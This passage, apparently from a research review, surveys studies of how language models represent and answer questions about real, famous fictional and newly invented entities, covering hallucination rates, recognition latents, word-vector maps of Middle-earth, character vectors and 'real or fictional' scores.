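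The wording of the prompt had a large effect. These figures come from prompts that told the model to answer "with a single short phrase", which leaves little room for admitting ignorance. Without that instruction, Llama gave only a handful of invented answers. When models were told to answer only if they knew the answer, hallucinations fell to zero or nearly zero in most of them. This suggests that the models often had some signal that they lacked the facts, but that the demand for a short answer outweighed it. The instruction to answer only if they knew would also need testing on familiar names, because a model that refuses everything would also score zero. Measuring the recognition latents on SyntHal's names could show more directly whether the signal was missing or was present but didn't stop the model from answering.

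Lu and colleagues propose that models invent answers more readily for linear relations. They measured linearity on real facts, by fitting a map from subjects to answers and calculating

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

on facts they had left out of the fitting. Here s is the subject's vector, o the vector of the right answer and ô = Ws + b the map's prediction. If the subject's vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the answer and the prediction has a cosine of 0.9, the improvement is 0.8.

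A map from landmarks to countries gives a result for any input. Suppose the hidden state for "Tedoso Hall" contains little except that the name sounds like a building. The map still adds its constant b, which moves the result into the region where countries lie, and the model can then choose a common one. For a relation such as a company's chief executive, a shared map works less well, and the model depends more on having learned the individual fact. If it hasn't learned that fact, it has less to base an answer on, so it should refuse more often.

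The results fit this hypothesis. Across the 15 relations, the more linear ones tended to have higher rates of invented answers, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 depending on the model. Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects. About 81% were plausible answers of the right kind, such as the wrong country for a landmark. This share tended to be higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. One model named Nike as the developer of the "iISO flash shoe", a real camera part. The relation between a person and their father is less linear, and there a model named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", a name that belongs to no publicly known person.

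Another explanation is that linear relations tend to have fewer possible answers. There are far fewer constellations and countries than fathers, so a model can guess one more easily whether or not its internal map is linear. Lu and colleagues controlled for this with several measures of how varied the real answers are. Linearity remained a significant predictor in five of six versions of the check, but not in the one that used the effective number of different answers. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate. Lu and colleagues also didn't apply the fitted maps to the invented names, or change the hidden states to see whether the answers changed, and they describe their evidence as suggestive rather than causal.

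Either explanation could also account for the builder that Llama made up for the Austral Tower.

### A confident height for Mount Silverhorn

An invented answer can look as confident as a recalled one. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compares the two in Phi-2 by running two prompts that differ in one respect, subtracting one hidden state from the other, and multiplying the difference by the model's output table. The highest-scoring words show what one prompt has that the other lacks. Multiplying a single hidden state by the table mostly gives common words such as "not" and "more", which the subtraction cancels.

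For one comparison, he made up a mountain. The prompts for Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn both describe it as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps and end with "rises to". The prompt for Mount Everest has the same form:

| Mountain | Entropy of the next token | Height the model gives | Words that distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 1.23 | 29,032 ft | Nepal, Tibet, Himalaya |
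| Cook | 2.14 | 3,724 m | volcano, climbers, Peaks |
| Silverhorn | 2.36 | about 2,800 m | 1100, 1200, 1300 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is 0 when the model is certain. It is nearly the same for Mount Cook and Mount Silverhorn, although the model's height for Mount Cook is correct and its height for Mount Silverhorn is made up. Geographical terms appeared for both real mountains, whereas for Mount Silverhorn Tuomi found only numbers in a typical range and no geographical knowledge at any layer.

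The description in the Silverhorn prompt is true only of Mount Cook, so the model could have answered 3,724 metres by ignoring the name. It gave a different height, which suggests that it treated Silverhorn as a separate mountain and guessed.

Tuomi found the same contrast for inventors and scientists. Nikola Tesla's name led to words about alternating current and Marie Curie's to words about radioactivity. The made-up names "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" and "Helena Brandström" led only to fragments of the names themselves, although the model generated text in which he had invented the first practical electric motor and she had discovered a new species of moth. The result was the same when Tuomi used a made-up name with the same number of tokens as the real one.

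The method has several weaknesses as a test of what a vector encodes. The words it finds are associations and can be false, as when they suggest that Mount Cook is a volcano. Tuomi chose the pairs by hand and published the most illustrative of several hundred readings. All the comparisons of real and invented entities come from one model. Subtraction also removes everything the two prompts share. The hidden state for Mount Silverhorn may well represent a high mountain in New Zealand, but the one for Mount Cook does too, so that information cancels out.

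Information can also be too weak to show up. By Tuomi's estimate, a word stands out from chance in Phi-2 only if its output row has a cosine of more than about 0.09 with the difference vector. In another of his experiments, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" at the word "dog" gave no clear food words, yet a linear probe classified "hot dog" as food with near certainty. The absence of geographical words for Mount Silverhorn is therefore weaker evidence than their presence for Mount Everest.

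### Recall and existence

Ferrando and colleagues selected the unknown latent using players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and they counted an entity as unknown when the model got every attribute wrong. So although the latent is also active on names like "Michael Joordan", its activity doesn't mean that an entity doesn't exist.

A check on new songs supports the same reading. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown latents were active more often on these titles, and the known latents less often. The songs exist, but the models had no opportunity to learn about them. (Some titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.)

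SyntHal can't be used to separate the effect of a name being invented from the effect of it being unfamiliar, because its names were chosen to be both. Even there, the boundary is uncertain, since one of its invented people is called Emily Brown, a name that many real people have. Gemma's reply that it had no information about her father was appropriate whether or not she exists.

Tuomi's comparisons have the same limitation because they compare famous people and mountains with invented ones. It would be useful to add a real but obscure mountain. If its name also led only to typical numbers, the missing geographical words would reflect what Phi-2 can recall. If it led to geographical words even though the model could recall none of the mountain's attributes, the contrast would have to depend on something other than recall. The results for the new songs make the first outcome more likely.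 Testing whether a model separately marks an entity as unreal would require well-documented fictional entities, which the model can recall facts about.

The evidence is weakest for entities that a model knows only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right, and many small towns and minor historical figures probably belong in that group. The known latent might be weakly active for such names, or both latents might be inactive. Researchers could test whether recognition increases gradually or switches on at some point by plotting the strength of each latent against the number of facts the model gets right, using entities that the training text rarely mentions.

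## Fictional places and people, famous and newly invented

Famous fictional people and places can be used to separate the effect of being fictional from the effect of being unfamiliar. The made-up Mount Silverhorn could not, because it was both. Harry Potter and Tolkien's Middle-earth don't exist, but a large language model's training text describes them at length. A vector for a famous fictional city should therefore encode much the same kinds of information as a vector for a real one.

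### A map of Middle-earth

Barenholtz found that static word vectors contain enough information for a rough map of real places. The same is true of cities that exist only in novels. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) estimated the positions of Middle-earth's cities from the text of *The Hobbit* and the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. Their estimates correlated with the cities' longitude and latitude in Tolkien's world.

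The approach comes from *Language encodes geographical information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009), which applied it to newspapers and the 50 largest US cities. *The Chinese Route Argument* (Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai, 2012) describes the steps in a similar study of Chinese and Arabic texts. The first step is to count how often each word occurs in each paragraph. Latent semantic analysis then compresses each word's counts into 300 numbers, which form a static word vector. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear in the same paragraphs, or in different paragraphs with similar vocabulary. Finally, multidimensional scaling arranges the cities in two dimensions so that cities with similar vectors lie close together.

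Unlike a probe, this procedure never uses the true location of any city. The sheet therefore has no north and no scale. To compare it with a map, the researchers use bidimensional regression, which shifts, rotates and resizes the sheet until it fits as well as possible. In its simplest form, it predicts a city's map position (x, y) from its position (u, v) on the sheet:

x = a + cu − dv

y = b + du + cv.

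Here a and b shift the sheet, and c and d rotate and resize it. Suppose three cities lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the sheet and at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0) on the map. Then d = 2, with the other three numbers at 0, gives a perfect fit by rotating the sheet a quarter turn and doubling its size.

The correlation between the fitted sheet and the real map was 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities and 0.53 for 50 cities in the Middle East. Random pairings of positions averaged 0.13 in both cases, because even random positions can be fitted to some degree by regression. This chance value rises with fewer cities and would be about 0.3 with only ten, so it matters for a fictional world with few named cities.

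A correlation of 0.57 also allows large errors. On the sheet for China, Beijing is next to Shanghai, though the two cities are more than 1,000 km apart, and on the opposite side from Tangshan, which is only about 150 km from Beijing. Writers probably mention Beijing and Shanghai for many of the same reasons, such as politics and trade, and the vectors encode this similarity along with geography.

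The plot of Tolkien's books may help. The characters travel on foot or on horseback, so places that are close together tend to come up in the same chapters. Avery, Goldstone and Jones found in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* that traditional word-vector methods could rebuild a map only when the names of the cities occurred together in the text. They also built a model that stores individual instances of text, and it could rebuild a map regardless of how often the city names occurred together. Karkada and colleagues' circle of month names also did not depend on the names occurring together.

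The method doesn't require understanding the text, either. *A map of words* (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that applied it to the undeciphered Indus script to estimate the relative locations of archaeological sites.

Louwerse and Benesh also asked two groups of people to draw the cities of Middle-earth on paper. One group had read Tolkien's books, and the other had memorized a map without ever seeing the text. The two groups' estimates were very similar, but Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013) report some differences in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*. The map group's drawings matched the true map more closely, while the readers' drawings matched the positions computed from the text more closely.

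This suggests that readers learn some geography from the same patterns that the vectors encode. But most editions of *The Lord of the Rings* contain a map, so many of the readers had probably seen one. Tillman and colleagues add that drawing is a perceptual task, which could bias estimates of how much people rely on language.

A vector can therefore encode roughly where one fictional city lies relative to another, and the method treats such a city the same way as Beijing. But Louwerse and Benesh did not examine a language model. A language model's training text also mentions the cities of Middle-earth in film reviews, game guides and fan discussions, which could make the encoded locations more or less accurate.

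Exact relations seem harder to recover than rough positions. *Relation Extraction Datasets in the Digital Humanities Domain* (2019) trained word vectors on fantasy series by J. K. Rowling and George R. R. Martin and tested them on 31,362 items. Most of the tasks were very hard for vectors trained on so little text. Pretrained vectors from larger collections could not be used instead because they lacked most of the characters and places.

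### Telling characters apart

Bruera and Herbelot (2021), in *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers*, tested whether a character's vector identifies the individual or only encodes that the character is a person in a particular novel. In 59 popular novels, they replaced the different forms of each character's name with one label, so that "Mr. Darcy" and "Darcy" counted as the same person. They then split each novel in half and computed a vector for each character from each half.

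For every vector from one half, Bruera and Herbelot ranked all the characters' vectors from the other half by cosine similarity. A rank of 1 means that the most similar vector belongs to the same character. If a novel has five characters with ranks of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, its score is the median, 2. A model's overall score is the median across the 59 novels. For comparison, they ran the same test on an equal number of each novel's most frequent common nouns.

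They tested several methods, from simple co-occurrence counts and word2vec to ELMo and BERT, which compute vectors in context. For ELMo and BERT, they hid the character's name in each sentence and averaged the hidden states at that position over all mentions. Because the name was hidden, the vector had to come from the surrounding words rather than from what the models had already learned about the name.

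Every method matched common nouns better than characters. The nouns most often ranked 1, while the characters' ranks were much more spread out. Bruera and Herbelot relate this to a difference in meaning, since a common noun refers to a class of things and a name to one individual. Characters in the same novel also have a lot in common. Elizabeth and Jane Bennet both talk, walk and write letters, often in the same scenes, whereas words like "letter" and "horse" appear in quite different contexts.

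Characters could also be harder to match because they change during the story, but Bruera and Herbelot got the same results when they shuffled the sentences before splitting each novel, which mixed early and late scenes. The difference in the amount of text is a more serious concern. They chose the most frequent nouns but included every character with more than ten mentions. A character mentioned twelve times has about six mentions in each half, which is very little text for learning a vector.

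Scores were also worse in novels with more characters, and Bruera and Herbelot conclude that the vectors become confused with one another as characters are added. Part of this effect comes from having more characters to rank, since random guessing gives a median rank of about 5.5 with ten characters and 20.5 with forty. The comparison with nouns avoids this problem because each novel had the same number of characters and nouns.

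A harder version of the test involved matching characters in a novel with the same characters in its Wikipedia article. ELMo and BERT did about as well as they had with two halves of a novel, but still worse on characters than on nouns. The methods based on word2vec did very poorly. The ELMo and BERT vectors therefore encode something about a character that is the same in a story and in an encyclopedia.

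These results show that a vector can encode some of what distinguishes one fictional person from another, though vectors distinguish common nouns more reliably. The test included no real people, so the results don't show that fictional people are harder to represent than real ones. The vectors of people in a history of one royal court might be just as hard to tell apart.

### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

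If a fictional city's vector encodes its surroundings in the same way as a real city's, a model needs other information to tell that the city does not exist. Familiarity can't provide it, because many fictional entities are more familiar than most real ones. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used 21 open models to compare statements about famous fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, with statements about newly invented entities, such as one that places the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

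They used the probability that the models gave to a statement's final words to estimate how familiar each kind of statement was. True statements about real things were the most familiar, followed by false statements about real things, statements about famous fiction, and statements about invented entities. The wording partly explains this order. "Pacific Ocean" is a common phrase, while "Jamoates" is a made-up word that a model is unlikely to predict, regardless of what it represents about Norminsk.

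In the main experiment, Dies and colleagues asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of the prompt, and calculated

retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted / true statements accepted before.

If a model accepts 200 true statements at first and stops accepting 54 of them, the rate is 0.27. The table gives the median rate across the models for two of the three subjects:

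| Statements at the start of the prompt | Locations of cities | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, only statements that are true in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Famous fiction, including statements that are false in the story | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real names | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional names | 0.53 | 0.67 |

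Invented statements disrupted the models' judgments much more than famous fiction did. Statements that are true in their story caused the least disruption, which suggests the models were also sensitive to what is true in a fictional world.

But the experiment measures answers about real things, so it does not show that a model represents Bikini Bottom as unreal. A hundred sentences full of unknown words may make the prompt look like an exercise in nonsense, which would make "neither true nor false" a more reasonable answer to the next question. Dies and colleagues count that answer as a retraction.

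The researchers also trained linear probes to separate true statements from all others, then retrained them with fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The retrained probes rejected less than 2% of the true statements about cities that the original probes had accepted, and less than 8% of those about words. The effect is small partly because only the labels changed while the hidden states stayed the same, and a linear probe can often accept an additional group of statements without rejecting the old one.

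### Asking whether an entity is real

A more direct test asks the model about the entity itself. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, use prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

reality score = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.06 and "fictional" 0.02, the score is 0.06/0.08 = 75%. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of all other next words. Nutter and colleagues averaged the score over several phrasings and system prompts, and used it to check whether certain kinds of training damage a model's ability to distinguish real from fictional. The scores from before this training show what ordinary models represent.

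They compared three groups of entities and reported the differences between the groups' average scores. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, real entities scored 84.8 percentage points higher than famous fictional ones and 87.4 points higher than invented ones. In Llama 3.3 70B, the differences were 86.5 and 78.0 points. Since no average can be below 0% or above 100%, these differences set limits on the averages themselves:

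| Group | Examples | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Princess Diana, penicillin | at least 87.4% | at least 86.5% |
| Famous fiction | Cyberdyne Systems, Millennium Falcon | at most 15.2% | at most 13.5% |
| Invented | tavoxidine, Orrenhaus Labs | at most 12.6% | at most 22.0% |

Qwen gave Harry Potter a score of 1% and Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in the film *Blade Runner*, a score of 3%. If the score depended only on familiarity, Harry Potter would have scored about as high as Princess Diana. The model must therefore use information about existence separate from whether it recognises the name. The recognition latents described earlier could not show this, because the researchers chose them using only real entities.

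Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, use the same measure with three wordings and three system prompts. They subtract the average score of 24 fictional entities from that of 24 real ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. They calculate this difference separately for famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, and for invented names, such as "orrenite" and "the Ondari River". Separate results are useful because a model could reach the same answer about the two groups in different ways.

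A model can recall that Hogwarts appears in a series of novels, but it has nothing to recall about the Ondari River, so it may answer "fictional" only because the name is unfamiliar. The question doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. A real river that hardly appears in the training text might get an equally low score, and neither study includes a group of such entities to check this.

The wording of an invented name also seems to matter. Nutter and colleagues tested another group of invented entities before teaching the models about them. This group had an average score of 25.1% in Qwen and 38.5% in Llama, clearly higher than the other invented names. The models had no facts about either group, so the difference probably came from the names themselves or the kinds of things they seemed to refer to.

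These scores do not show whether the vector for a name encodes whether the entity exists. The hidden state at "Potter" might already encode that he is fictional, or it might encode only who he is, with the model inferring that he is fictional when it processes the question. Nutter and colleagues examined the models' internal activations with linear probes. They trained the probes to separate true from false statements about unrelated facts, then applied them to statements that an entity exists.

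In Qwen, the probes averaged 76% for real entities and 45% for invented ones, a much smaller gap than in the model's answers. The signal in the hidden states may be weaker, or probes trained on general facts may not transfer well to statements about existence. In a separate comparison, the probes in both models ranked a random statement about a real entity above a random one about a fictional entity 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

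Each statement raised the question of existence, so even this is not evidence about the name alone. A stricter test would train a probe to separate real people from fictional ones, using the hidden state at the last token of the name in a neutral sentence such as "She was reading about Harry Potter". The two groups would need to be equally famous, and a control would have to rule out that the probe was only detecting words associated with films and novels. To find out whether the model uses the signal, researchers could then remove it from the hidden state and ask the model whether the person is real.

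### Why different models invent the same answers

Different models tend to agree even on answers about things that do not exist. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found this in *Shared Imagination*, using 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families. One model made up a concept in a field such as physics, wrote a multiple-choice question about it and marked one of four answers as correct. Another model, which had never seen the concept, then tried to answer it.

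The concepts did not exist, so there was nothing to know about them, and guessing would give 25%. The models chose the marked answer 54% of the time. This rose to 86% when the first model wrote a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, even though the second model never saw the paragraph. These percentages exclude questions that a model refused to answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models.

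Zhou and colleagues looked for a simple explanation. They answered 340 of the questions themselves and did not do well. The marked answer was often the longest, especially in questions based on a paragraph, but always choosing the longest would have scored lower than the models did. Choosing the answer that was most predictable to a model gave the marked answer about a third of the time for questions written directly and about half the time for paragraph-based ones. The models must have used some combination of clues that Zhou and colleagues could not identify.

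The agreement seems to depend on something recent models share. The base version of Mistral 7B, which had no later training as an assistant, also chose the marked answers often, but GPT-NeoX 20B, an older open model, chose them much less often. Recent models learn from similar text, which may lead them to make similar predictions about what a textbook contains and what a correct answer looks like.

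A consistent answer about an invented entity is therefore weak evidence that the entity's vector contains that answer, and the same may apply to the Austral Tower's false builder. But the models in *Shared Imagination* only had to choose among four answers, and the wording of the question and the answers contained clues, so the experiment does not show that different models would name the same builder when asked an open question.

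A simple control would replace the invented concept's name with another invented name and leave the rest of the question unchanged. If the models still chose the same answers, the name had no effect on their choices. For a trained token, researchers could also check whether other models invent the same details when given the written name.

Zhou and colleagues also found that models were better at identifying an invented concept when asked directly whether it was real than when "the concept does not exist" was a fifth answer to a multiple-choice question. A model may therefore give a plausible answer about Norminsk even if it would call Norminsk fictional when asked directly.

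### Four kinds of entity compared

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on decoding, recognition and trained tokens. "Open" marks questions that none of the studies tested.

| Kind of entity | What its vector encodes | Recognition signal | Answer to "real or fictional?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered real, such as Paris | Type, country or century, and some finer detail. Linear maps can recover many facts from hidden states. | The latent for known names is often active. | Real, with an average score of at least 86.5% |
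| Thinly covered real, such as a small village | Less than for famous entities, and partly what the name suggests. How much individual detail remains is open. | The latent for unknown names is more often active on songs released after training. Whether recognition increases gradually is open. | Open |
| Known fiction, such as Harry Potter | Static vectors encode rough positions in Middle-earth. Vectors built from context partly identify characters. Whether a large language model's hidden states contain a map of a fictional world is open. | Open for fictional characters and places | Fictional, with an average score of at most 15.2% |
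| Invented, such as Norminsk | What the name suggests. A token trained on an invented article can add a general theme and a city, but got the builder and height wrong. | The latent for unknown names is active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan". | Usually fictional, but average scores reached 38.5% for one group of names |
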